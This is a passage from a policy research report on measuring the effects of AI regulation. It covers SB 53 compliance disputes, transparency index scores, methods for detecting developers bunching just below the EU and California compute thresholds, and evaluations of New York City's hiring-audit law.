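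xAI published no account of any of its four traced revisions. The last ran from December 2025 to June 2026 and contained 44 material changes by Zhu's definition. If SB 53 covered that revision, xAI owed the public a justification. SB 53 does not define a material modification, though, so a count of changed commitments can't show whether the company broke the law.

### A second framework at Anthropic

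SB 53 seems to have produced one new document. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet it and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, calls the new document "significantly thinner" and says it has risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns on these issues, but Zhu's comparison supports part of the account. In version 3.0 of the voluntary policy, Anthropic moved its commitments on security audits to the compliance document without telling readers where they had gone.

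Kim found a similar response among patent applicants. If a company can choose which of its promises the state will enforce, it has a reason to choose the easier ones. It is less clear whether SB 53 weakened the voluntary policy. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development in February 2026, a month after the law took effect, but its chief scientist blamed competitors who were racing ahead. The company had faced that pressure before SB 53 existed.

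Public records can also be incomplete. The same document's changelog describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but Anthropic has withdrawn the first three, so nobody outside the company can check the changelog against them.

### Disputes over SB 53 compliance

Outsiders have begun to check individual releases against the frameworks. The first public dispute began in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated as a high cybersecurity risk. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported the Midas Project's complaint that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards at that level and that the company had not applied them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed the model could not do. It admitted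 the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said the safety report published with the model clarified the point. The California attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

The other case began on 12 February 2026, when Google released an upgraded "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3 that more than doubled Gemini 3 Pro's score on a well-known reasoning test. According to Gallagher, Google said the mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing risk evaluations applied. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a new model card, and Gallagher infers that the upgraded mode had been running on the newer model all along. If so, Google published the new model's report seven days after making the model available to users, although SB 53 requires the report at or before deployment.

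Neither dispute has an official ruling, so neither can be counted as a violation. But in both, critics could quote the company's own text against it, a benefit of publication that a count of documents misses. The Midas Project was already monitoring frameworks before SB 53, however, and could have made the same complaint about a voluntary one. The law added a possible penalty and gave the attorney general a reason to read the complaint.

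### Transparency scores and mentions of the AI Act

A broader measure exists in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academics have published three times since 2023. It awards companies a point for each of 100 pieces of information they disclose, from training data to the policies that govern users. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, give the averages:

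| Edition | Companies | Average score | Source of information | Indicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | Public documents | Original 100 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | Reports written by the companies | Original 100 |
| 2025 | 13 | 40.69 | Company reports, plus the researchers' own search for six companies | New set of 100 |

The fall in scores in 2025 came after the EU's duties began, but it is weak evidence of the law's effect because the researchers had also rewritten the indicators and added companies such as DeepSeek and xAI. Scores also fell at companies included in both of the last two editions, by 2 points at Amazon, 14 at OpenAI and 37 at Mistral, but those companies were scored on the new indicators too. A few declines in disclosure are definite. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

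In 2024, academics asked companies to report on the same indicators, and each company released new information on an average of 16.6 of them. No AI disclosure law applied to the companies at the time. The request was enough to raise the average score by 21 points in seven months, so a study of SB 53 or the AI Act can't assume that disclosure would have stayed the same without those laws.

Companies that signed the EU's code of practice scored slightly higher on the Index in 2025 than those that did not. Signing was voluntary, and companies comfortable with disclosure are more likely to sign, so the gap may have existed before the code. Wan and colleagues trace most of the gap to information about how people may use the models. Companies that wrote their own reports for the Index scored considerably higher than those that did not, which suggests that the scores partly measure willingness to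 cooperate with the researchers.

Mojica-Hanke and colleagues searched Hugging Face for any response to the AI Act among ordinary developers. Of more than 4.2 million repository cards (the pages that describe a model, dataset or application), 1,394 (0.033%) mentioned the Act. Of these, 1,129 contained statements about compliance or responsibility, often a single sentence. Nine contained arguments that the Act did not apply, and one of these wrongly presented a figure of 10^23 FLOP from the Commission's non-binding guidelines as a threshold in the Act itself.

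The 0.033% is not a compliance rate, because developers can comply without mentioning it and some mentions may be empty claims. Many of those cards also describe datasets, demos and small models that the duties for general-purpose models never covered. The cards show their contents only as of September 2026, with no earlier snapshot for comparison. Complaints are no better as a measure, since one user started ten of the 15 discussions that alleged violations.

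One mention did record a decision, in a discussion in which the owners of the image generators Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1 explained that they had withdrawn the models partly in anticipation of the Act's requirements. Counting mentions gives this one the same weight as a pasted disclaimer.

### Required and unrequired items in the same report

A better design compares the items SB 53 requires in a transparency report with those it leaves to the company. The change in the unrequired items can serve as an estimate of how the required items would have changed without the law. Subtracting it from the change in the required items is difference-in-differences, with items in place of companies. A new chief executive who favours openness, or a more capable model that attracts more scrutiny, would tend to affect both sets of items, and the subtraction would remove that common change. The Index's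 100 indicators already include unrequired items, such as energy use and the cost of training.

The measured effect of SB 53 depends heavily on which disclosures are compared. Companies were announcing release dates and supported languages long before the law, so those disclosures had no room to increase. Summaries of risk assessments and of outside evaluators' roles are more informative. Training data disclosure can't serve as a comparison item that isn't required, because the EU requires it and so does AB 2013, which took effect on the same day as SB 53. Developers might also have disclosed more about risk even without the law, as models became more dangerous, which would make the law look more effective than it was.

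Companies could also publish less of what the law does not require. In an invented example, a report could contain ten required and ten unrequired items. Before the law a company discloses six of the first and five of the second, and afterwards nine and four, because its lawyers now remove anything optional. The estimate is

$$(90\% - 60\%) - (40\% - 50\%) = 40 \text{ points}$$

but the required items rose by only 30 points, and the whole report grew from 11 items to 13. The researcher should therefore report both changes separately as well as the difference. The same approach would work on frameworks. If SB 53 improved them, Stelling and colleagues' scores should rise more on subjects the law names, such as the security of model weights, than on ones it does not, such as a dedicated executive for risk.

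### Developers above and below 500 million dollars

SB 53's revenue threshold allows a second comparison. The California Assembly committee that analysed the bill listed among its amendments a lighter transparency report for developers with less than 500 million dollars in revenue. Developers on both sides of the threshold must publish the seven basic items, but only the larger ones need a framework and risk summaries. Comparing the two groups can therefore estimate the effect of these extra duties, but not the effect of the rest of the law.

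Ideally, a study would compare companies just above and just below the $500 million revenue threshold, since a small difference in revenue should have little effect on safety practice. But few companies near that threshold have trained a model above 10^26 FLOP, and private companies rarely publish exact revenue. Comparing companies further from the threshold is harder to interpret because larger companies have more staff to write reports and more journalists reading them. Following one company as it grows past the threshold would avoid some of these problems, because the law uses the previous calendar year's revenue and the date the new duties begin is therefore predictable. However, a company expecting to cross the threshold next year may publish its framework early, and one that already has a voluntary framework may change nothing.

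### Models released before and after a cut-off

The EU gives older models extra time to comply, so researchers can compare one company's models from before and after the cut-off, which removes differences between companies. For training-data summaries, the cut-off was 2 August 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days later, although releasing it a week earlier would have given the company two more years to comply. This is some evidence that OpenAI did not time the release around the rule. Such timing would make the models on either side of the cut-off hard to compare.

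Spillover is a bigger problem. Microsoft has published summaries for Phi-1 and Phi-2, models from 2023 that do not need one until 2027. A comparison of its old and new models would show a small effect even if the Act had prompted every summary. Comparing each model with its own past would avoid this, but it would not separate the Act's effect from everything else that changed over time.

The rule on marking AI-generated content allows a shorter and cleaner test. From 2 August 2026, systems that generate images, audio, video or text must mark their output in a way that software can detect, for example with a watermark. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues note that systems already on the market had until 2 December. During those four months, a company with an old and a new image generator had to mark only the new one's output. Researchers could generate images with both every week and check for the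 mark, without relying on the company's statements.

If the law caused the marking, new systems should have carried marks from their first day and old ones should have gained them by December. If both carried marks in August, the company may have been marking anyway, or it may have built one tool for all its products to comply. Only samples from before the summer could show which. Reluctant companies might also have rushed releases in July, as inventors rushed to file patent applications before June 1995, so an unusual number of launches that month would be a warning sign. The window has now closed, so the study depends on someone having saved output from the older systems while it was open. Images posted online are a poor substitute, because many websites strip out the hidden data that can hold a mark.

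## Do developers train just below compute thresholds?

When a law imposes new duties above a training compute threshold, a developer planning a model slightly over it has a reason to train with slightly less compute. Economists call the resulting pile-up of cases on the favourable side of a legal threshold "bunching", and they have a standard method for detecting it. Nobody seems to have applied that method to AI training compute yet. Public estimates show no bunching below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but they are too few and too rough to rule it out.

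### What each threshold triggers

The thresholds in the table come from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the AI Act, SB 53 and Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023).

| Training compute above | Source | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | Commission guidelines | The model probably counts as general-purpose, so its developer must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a training-content summary |
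| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | The law presumes a systemic risk, so the developer must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against attack |
| 10^26 operations | SB 53 | The developer must publish transparency reports and report critical incidents; above 500 million dollars in revenue, it also needs a safety framework and risk summaries |
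| 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Executive Order 14110 (repealed) | The company had to tell the federal government about its training plans, its security, who held the model's weights and how the model did in safety tests |

Neither European threshold strictly determines a developer's duties. The 10^23 threshold is indicative and applies only to models that generate language, or generate images or video from text. A model above it that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, while a model below it that handles a wide range of tasks is. A developer whose model reaches 10^25 can argue that it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model that used less compute as posing systemic risk. Stopping at 9 × 10^24 therefore improves a developer's chances of avoiding the duties but doesn't guarantee it, which weakens the incentive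 to stop there.

SB 53 sets a strict compute threshold, but how much a company avoids by staying under it depends on what it has already trained. Most of the law's duties apply to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A company that already has such a model needs a framework whatever it does next, so keeping its next model under the threshold would let it avoid little more than one transparency report. A company approaching the threshold for the first time would avoid much more by staying under it.

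Bunching also depends on how a threshold compares with the largest models. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) placed the American order's threshold above the largest models of the time and the EU's level with them. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the training compute of the largest models has doubled about every six months, so it grows tenfold in roughly 20 months. A fixed threshold therefore has no models near it at first, then has the leading developers' models near it for a year or two, and later those of mid-sized developers. A company competing for the lead has little reason to limit its training compute to avoid paperwork, so bunching seems most likely in the last phase.

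### How to find a pile-up

A researcher first sorts models into bins by training compute. Each bin should cover the same ratio (say, a doubling) because compute varies by factors of thousands. The researcher then fits a smooth curve to the counts in bins well away from the threshold and extends the curve across it. The curve is the counterfactual, an estimate of how many models each bin would hold if the threshold did not exist.

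*Discretion at the Margin* (2026), a study of public contracts in Colombia, where contracts above a certain value need a full tender, fits the curve as a polynomial:

$$\hat{c}_j = \sum_{k=0}^{p} \hat{\beta}_k (z_j - 1)^k$$

Here ĉ is the expected count in bin j, z is the bin's position as a multiple of the threshold, and the β values set the shape of the curve. For compute, the logarithm of z could replace z − 1, since both are zero at the threshold. The fit leaves out a window of bins around the threshold, because including them would pull the curve upwards and make the pile-up look smaller than it is.

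The researcher then adds up the excess below the line and the shortfall above it, where n is the number of models actually found in a bin:

$$\text{excess} = \sum_{\text{below}} (n_j - \hat{c}_j) \qquad\qquad \text{gap} = \sum_{\text{above}} (\hat{c}_j - n_j)$$

In a hypothetical example, the curve predicts 10 models in the bin just below the threshold and 10 in the bin just above, but the researcher finds 16 below and 4 above. The excess below and the shortfall above are both 6, so the researcher estimates that developers kept six models below the threshold that they would otherwise have trained slightly above it.

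The match between the two numbers is part of the evidence, because other causes leave different patterns:

| Models below (10 expected) | Models above (10 expected) | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | Six models moved below the line |
| 10 | 4 | Six developers gave up, or trained much larger models |
| 16 | 10 | Six extra models came from elsewhere, perhaps because that size is popular |

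The sample has to be large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. If each of the 20 models were equally likely to land on either side of the threshold, 16 or more would land below it only about 0.6% of the time. With five models, four or more would land below it 19% of the time, even though four of five is the same proportion as 16 of 20.

Round numbers can also produce a pile-up. In the Colombian data, 28% of contract values were multiples of one million pesos. The tender threshold varies by agency and year, so a pile-up caused by the rule should move with the threshold, while one caused by rounding should stay where it is. The study also runs the same calculation on types of purchase that have no value limit, where there should be no pile-up. AI compute thresholds are harder to check because they are all powers of ten, which are natural figures to aim for or round to.

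Most bunching methods also assume that people can choose their exact position relative to a threshold. *Causal Inference under Threshold Manipulation* (2025) points out that when they can't, the pile-up spreads out, and proposes modelling the whole distribution instead. AI developers can plan a training run closely, but later fine-tuning adds compute that they may not foresee. A cautious developer would leave some room below the threshold, so the excess might stretch from 5 × 10^24 to 9 × 10^24. The researcher would then have to exclude a wider window, and the counterfactual would depend more on the assumed shape of the curve.

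### French firms, rare diseases and Nvidia's chips

French labour law becomes much more burdensome once a firm has 50 employees, and firms cluster at 49. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) examines whether the rule also affects patenting. An early version covered more than 150,000 firms from 1994 to 2007, according to ITIF (2021), a Washington think tank. The share of firms that innovate fell sharply just below the threshold, and innovation by firms there responded less to growth in demand for their products. This would make sense if a firm with 48 employees expects a successful invention to push it past 50, where the costs of the rule would take part of the reward.

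Aghion and colleagues fitted a model to these patterns and estimated in a working paper that the rule lowers total French innovation by about 5.4%. IDP's *Regulation and Innovation*, which summarizes the published version, gives 5.7%. The working paper put the cost to the public at 2.2% of consumption. Four-fifths of that came from firms innovating less, and the rest from the rule keeping firms small and discouraging new ones. These totals depend on the model, so they are less certain than the dip below 50, which is visible in the data.

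The rule reduced only incremental patents, which improve existing technology. Aghion and colleagues explain that a firm willing to bear the regulatory costs will aim for a breakthrough that takes it well past the threshold.

To avoid the EU's duties, a developer might cut a planned model from 1.2 × 10^25 to 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which gives up a fifth of its compute, or about two months of growth at the pace of the largest models. A developer planning a 4 × 10^25 FLOP model would be much less likely to make the cut, because it would give up about a year of growth. A bunching study would therefore measure the response of developers whose planned models were already close to the threshold, and would miss any effect on the rest.

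The US Orphan Drug Act of 1983 is a different case because companies can move below its threshold without changing the product. It offers tax credits and seven years of market exclusivity for drugs that treat diseases affecting fewer than 200,000 people in the United States. A company with a drug for a more common disease can seek approval for a narrower group, such as cancer patients with a particular mutation. The Food and Drug Administration accepts a subgroup only if there is a medical reason why the drug would not suit other patients. Even so, if applications clustered just below 200,000, a count alone could not show whether companies were developing drugs for rarer diseases, as Congress intended, or dividing common diseases into smaller ones.

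The nearest case in AI is Nvidia's design of chips to fit under US export limits. In October 2022, the US government began to require a licence to sell China chips that combined high processing speed with a connection to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's A100 had a connection of exactly 600. About a month later, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing speed but a connection of 400. In October 2023, the government replaced the connection test with limits on processing performance. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored 2,368 on the new measure, just below one of the limits, 2,400.

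This evidence is stronger than a statistical pile-up because Nvidia said it had built the A800 to meet the rule, and because the A100 shows what it would have sold otherwise. But Nvidia also had much more at stake. It could not sell chips above the limit anywhere in China without a licence, whereas a developer above 10^25 FLOP can still sell in Europe if it carries out the extra duties. Nvidia's response shows that AI companies can design around a technical threshold within weeks, but it gives little idea of how many would do so to avoid a risk assessment.

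### Models near the EU's line

The best public data on training compute come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models. By mid-2025 it had identified 33 models that it estimated had used at least 10^25 FLOP. It gave a figure for 25 of them, which fall into the following bins:

| Estimated training compute | Models |
|---|---|
| 1 to 2 × 10^25 | 9 |
| 2 to 4 × 10^25 | 10 |
| 4 to 8 × 10^25 | 4 |
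| Above 8 × 10^25 | 2 |
| Above 10^25, no figure | 8 |

Six of the nine models in the first row used between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP: Inflection-2, Inflection-2.5, Mistral Large, GLM-4, Pangu Ultra and Aramco's Metabrain. The data therefore don't show the gap just above the threshold that would appear if developers had cut these models' compute to stay below it.

The timing makes this weak evidence against avoidance. Most of the six models came out before the EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024. All the released models on the list came out before the duties began in August 2025, so their developers have until 2027 to comply. Any avoidance of the threshold would have been in anticipation of the duties.

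The list also can't be used to count models just below the 10^25 threshold, because Epoch was searching for models above it. Epoch examined developers with enough hardware for very large training runs, and models that scored at least as well as the weakest ones known to be above the threshold. It named 22 more that it believed were below the threshold but could not confidently rule out. The search could miss smaller models that scored poorly, so finding fewer models just below the threshold than just above it would partly reflect where Epoch looked.

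The estimates for individual models are uncertain too. Epoch rates only three of its estimates for the six models as high-precision. Inflection said that Inflection-2.5 used 40% of the compute of GPT-4, which would put it at 8.4 × 10^24, below the threshold. Epoch assigned it 1.0 × 10^25 because Inflection-2.5 outperformed Inflection-2, which had used that much. That guess is reasonable, but a single guess like it can move a model across the threshold.

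Where developers published too little to calculate compute directly, Epoch inferred it from test scores. It checked this method on models with known compute, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Two of the seven checks put a model on the wrong side of 10^25 FLOP. Qwen-2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP but was estimated at 1.5 × 10^25, and a Llama 3 model used 6.3 × 10^24 but was estimated at 2.0 × 10^25. These were the only checks on models between 5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, the range where models would cluster if developers were training just below the threshold.

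Errors like these would hide bunching. If a share e of the models on each side ends up on the other, then

$$\text{observed difference} = (1 - 2e) \times \text{true difference}$$

In the invented example, 16 models are truly below the threshold and 4 are above it, a difference of 12. If the researcher puts a quarter of each group on the wrong side, they would find 13 below and 7 above, a difference of 6. If they misplace half of each group, the difference disappears.

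Researchers will be able to test for bunching in larger samples over the next few years. GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecast between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028. Many will come from developers well behind the leaders, for whom the duties take up a larger share of the budget. A change in the threshold would help researchers even more, because any bunching the rule causes should move with it. Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025) reported that France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to a change by April 2026. The debate may reduce bunching, since a developer who expects the threshold to rise has less reason to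 shrink a model now.

### The lines at 10^26 and 10^23

Only Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26, were above 10^26 on Epoch's list. Epoch calls the Claude Opus 4 figure speculative and thinks the true one was probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26, so that model may have been below 10^26.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) cites an Epoch estimate of 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-5, almost the same as the 6.4 × 10^25 on Epoch's list for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about half a year earlier. If compute had doubled in that time, as it usually did at the frontier, GPT-5 would have used about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, above the 10^26 threshold. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, after the federal order was repealed and before SB 53 was enacted, so no American rule with that threshold was in force. OpenAI might have stayed below it in anticipation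 of a state law, but a change in how it trained its models is a simpler explanation.

Far more models are near the 10^23 threshold. In *Tracking large-scale AI models*, Rahman, Owen and You (2024) counted 81 above it and another 86 that might be. They estimate that training at this scale costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, so legal and documentation work could be a noticeable part of a small developer's budget. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found that one developer on Hugging Face has already cited the threshold to claim an exemption, though that doesn't show that the developer chose the model's size to qualify for it.

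A pile-up at the 10^23 threshold would be hard to interpret because the Commission put the threshold where many models already were. It chose the compute that developers typically use to train a model with a billion parameters, and illustrated the choice with eight models, six of which were within a factor of two of 10^23. The smooth curve would need to allow for a natural peak at the threshold, which is easy to confuse with bunching. The law firm Freshfields notes that the Commission's draft had set the threshold at 10^22, so a developer who planned around the draft would have aimed at the wrong threshold.

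### Other reasons to use less training compute

Bengio and colleagues report that developers increasingly improve models by refining them after the first large training run and by letting them use more computing power to work out an answer, although larger initial runs still help. Much of the refinement is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success.

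Both the Commission's guidelines and SB 53 count reinforcement learning as training compute, but neither counts the compute used to run a model. *Beyond Training* (2026) found no compute threshold regime that imposes a duty based on that compute. A company that shifts spending from training to running its models can therefore end up below a threshold for purely commercial reasons.

Reinforcement learning can create a false pile-up in outside estimates. For many language models, training compute is roughly

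$$C \approx 6 \times P \times D$$

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives 9 × 10^24 FLOP. If reinforcement learning added another 2 × 10^24 that the developer did not publish, the legal total is 1.1 × 10^25. An outsider would record a model just below the line, though it was actually above.

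Some developers also have fewer chips to train on. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train its V3 model, about a third of the EU's threshold. It used H800 chips, which Nvidia made for China to comply with the 2022 US export rule. A shortage of fast chips, and the efficient methods DeepSeek developed in response, explain that figure better than European law does.

Bunching can in principle separate these causes from the effect of a threshold. A shift to reinforcement learning or a lack of chips would lower compute across a wide range of models. Fewer models would then exceed 10^25, which could look like avoidance in a before-and-after count, but the fitted curve would move down too and there would be no sharp step at 10^25. This method needs enough models to tell a step from a slope, and the public data for 2025 include too few.

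### Changing the count without changing the model

A developer can also fall below a threshold by counting compute differently, and the Commission's guidelines leave some room for this. Developers must count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including compute spent on generating private synthetic data (text or other material that an AI model produces for training). If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. But the developer may leave out compute used for publicly available synthetic data, safety evaluations, failed experiments, and training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning.

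The following figures are invented:

| Activity | Compute (10^24 FLOP) | Counts towards the EU line |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training run | 7.5 | Yes |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 1.3 | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data | 1.6 | Yes |
| Failed experiments | 1.0 | No |
| Training models that score answers | 0.4 | No |
| Safety evaluations | 0.2 | No |

The developer used 12.0 × 10^24 FLOP in all, of which 10.4 × 10^24 counts toward the threshold, so the model is above it. If the developer published the synthetic data, the counted compute would fall to 8.8 × 10^24 FLOP and the same model would be below the threshold. Publishing the data would also help competitors, so few companies would do it only to avoid the duties.

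The Commission has closed the most obvious loophole, splitting one model's training into several runs. It treats everything a developer does to a model after the start of the large initial run as part of the same model, and a developer who starts from existing weights must add the compute used to produce them. Developers can still use distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one, because the larger model's training compute does not count towards the smaller one's total. They distil models anyway because small ones are cheaper to run, so a distilled model below 10^25 is poor evidence of avoidance. Distillation is less useful for avoiding SB 53, since training the larger model makes the company a frontier developer even if it never releases that model.

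Companies that modify someone else's model face a separate threshold. According to the technology news site The Stack, the Commission's guidelines give them the duties of a general-purpose model developer only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For an original trained with 10^24 FLOP, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Because the threshold depends on the original model's compute, a researcher could check whether pile-ups follow it, as in Colombia, without confusing them with clustering at round numbers. But these companies rarely publish how much compute they used.

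The permitted margin of error in compute estimates could also let developers report a figure below a threshold. They may use any estimation method they judge accurate to within 30% of the reported figure, so a model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP could be reported at 9.5 × 10^24, just under the 10^25 threshold. The guidelines call for the developer's best judgement, so deliberately choosing the low end would breach them, but an outsider would struggle to prove it.

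One of the Commission's formulas multiplies the number of chips, the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The achieved share is the hardest to determine. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on two models, used the formula with the share measured at each stage of training and estimated 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP for the larger model. Assuming a uniform 30% would have lowered the estimate by a factor of about 2.2. Both results are far below the 10^25 threshold, so the choice made no legal difference. For a model estimated at 1.5 × 10^25, the same change of assumption would lower the estimate to about 7 × 10^24, which is below the threshold.

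Comparing developers' reported compute with independent estimates could show whether developers changed their training or only how they count compute. Both sets of figures should cluster just below the threshold if developers trained smaller models, but only the reported figures should if developers only counted differently. The independent estimates would have to be based on details such as chip numbers and training time, because test scores are too unreliable. For example, an estimate based on test scores would put Qwen-2.5 72B's compute at twice the reported figure, which was correct.

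## Have safety rules changed testing and release decisions?

A company's lawyers can satisfy most disclosure laws alone, but some rules bind the people who build and release models. The EU's AI Act requires developers to test for severe risks, and California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. Illinois S.B. 315 requires them to accept outside evaluation. A US order also kept two models off the market for a few weeks in 2026, until the government relented. The most careful measurements of the effects of such rules come from related cases: hiring software in New York, promises to the White House, European privacy law and an Italian ban on ChatGPT.

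### Outcomes to count

Researchers could follow five outcomes for AI developers.

| Outcome | How to count it | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to release | Days from the end of training to the public launch | Outsiders may not know when training ended |
| Outside testing | Share of releases that people outside the company tested first | Two days of access counts the same as two months |
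| Safeguards after a test | Releases where a test result led the developer to add protection | A weak test finds nothing to protect against |
| Models withheld | Finished models that the developer kept back or offered only to chosen customers | The public learns only of those the developer announces |
| Gap between US and EU launch | Days from the American launch to the European one | Privacy and competition law also delay launches |

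Time to release is the hardest measure to interpret. A law that requires a month of testing adds a month, unless the developer begins testing during training. Then the law has changed how the company works without changing the time to release.

Outside testing was spreading before any American law required it. According to CSIS, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed in 2026 to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, adding to its existing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. New York's legislators included mandatory outside evaluation in the RAISE Act but removed it after fierce opposition. If Illinois now enforces its outside testing requirement and the share of tested releases rises, the federal agreements will account for some of the increase. Comparing Illinois with other states won't separate the two effects, because companies release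 the same models in all of them.

Withheld models have a similar baseline problem. Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026, two months before the government intervened.

The launch gap is easier to handle, because a third country can serve as the comparison. Suppose a company's products used to reach both the EU and Britain 10 days after the United States. After a new EU rule they take 40 days to reach the EU and 20 to reach Britain. The estimated effect is

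$$(40 - 10) - (20 - 10) = 20 \text{ days}$$

Subtracting the British launch delay from the EU delay also removes much of the delay that privacy law causes, because Britain kept its own version of the EU's privacy law when it left. If a company launched a product in America 200 days ago and still hasn't launched it in the EU, the gap is at least 200 days and growing. Dropping such products because they have no European launch date would understate the delay most where the rule had the most effect.

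### New York's missing audits

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law to require outside audits of commercial AI. Since July 2023, employers who use certain automated hiring tools have had to get an independent audit every year, publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, though the city's law sets no minimum.

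For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acted as job seekers and checked 391 employers about five months after New York City's Local Law 144 took effect, finding 18 audits and 13 notices. The other 373 employers weren't necessarily violating the law by not publishing an audit. It covers a hiring tool only if the tool's output outweighs every other factor, stands alone, or overrules human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own hiring meets that definition. Two employers can therefore use identical software and have different duties. An employer without a published audit might also have no tool at all, or still be looking for an auditor.

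Some employers may have done the audit but not published it. The maximum fine of 1,500 dollars a day comes to 547,500 dollars a year, and a discrimination lawsuit based on a published audit could cost far more. This possibility also makes it hard to treat the published results as a representative sample. Nearly all of the ratios the students found were above 0.8, which one would expect either if the tools were fair or if employers with bad results didn't publish them.

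Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent more than a year collecting every audit they could find, 116 in total. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. The city keeps no central collection, and some employers overwrote old audits with new ones, so a researcher starting today could not reconstruct the early years from employers' websites. Many audits also lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues showed that the tools could often fall below 0.8 once those applicants were counted.

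The New York State Comptroller later reviewed how the city had enforced the law up to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city's consumer protection department had examined 32 published audits and found one problem, while the state's reviewers found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. Compliance would have looked almost perfect in the city's records, and the state's count was much higher even though no employer had changed what it did.

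Both figures leave out employers that published no audits. The 32 companies came from Cornell University and American Civil Liberties Union lists of employers with published audits, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Complaints could have exposed the rest, but three-quarters of the state's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the right department. The department accepted most of the state's recommendations but declined the one to look for violators by means other than complaints.

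The law changed how some employers behaved. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) describes employers who gave up the tools instead of auditing them. That evidence is anecdotal, but it matters for measurement because an employer who stops using a tool and one who ignores the law look the same in a count of audits. To learn whether hiring became fairer, a researcher would need selection rates from the same tool in New York and in cities without the law, before and after July 2023. Vendors are the most likely to have that data.

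### A weak rule that could make products less safe

The city put the duty on employers, most of whom lease their hiring tools, because it has no authority over vendors based elsewhere. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) presents a model in which a rule placed this way can reduce safety.

The model has a creator, who builds a general-purpose AI system, and a specialist, who adapts it for a particular use. The creator brings the system to a safety level of β₀, and the specialist raises it to β₁. Safer products earn more, and the two split the revenue. In the simplest version their payoffs are

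$$U_G = \delta r \beta_1 - c_0 \beta_0^2 \qquad\qquad U_D = (1-\delta) r \beta_1 - c_1 (\beta_1 - \beta_0)^2$$

U_G is the creator's payoff and U_D the specialist's, r is the revenue from each unit of safety, δ is the creator's share of that revenue, and c₀ and c₁ set how fast costs rise. If r = 4, the revenue is split evenly, and c₀ and c₁ both equal 1, each company earns 2 from each unit of safety. Adding x units costs a company x², so its marginal cost is 2x. Each company stops at one unit, where its marginal cost equals the 2 it earns, so the product's safety level is 2.

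Now a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach 1.6, below its current level of 2. This gives the creator a reason to stop spending on safety, because it knows the specialist must reach 1.6 whatever the creator does. If the creator spends nothing on safety, its revenue falls from 4 to 3.2 but it saves a cost of 1, so it comes out 0.2 ahead.

| Rule | Creator's safety level | Final safety level | Creator's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
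|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Specialist must reach 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 0.64 |
| Creator must reach 1.2 and specialist 2.4 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.36 | 3.36 |

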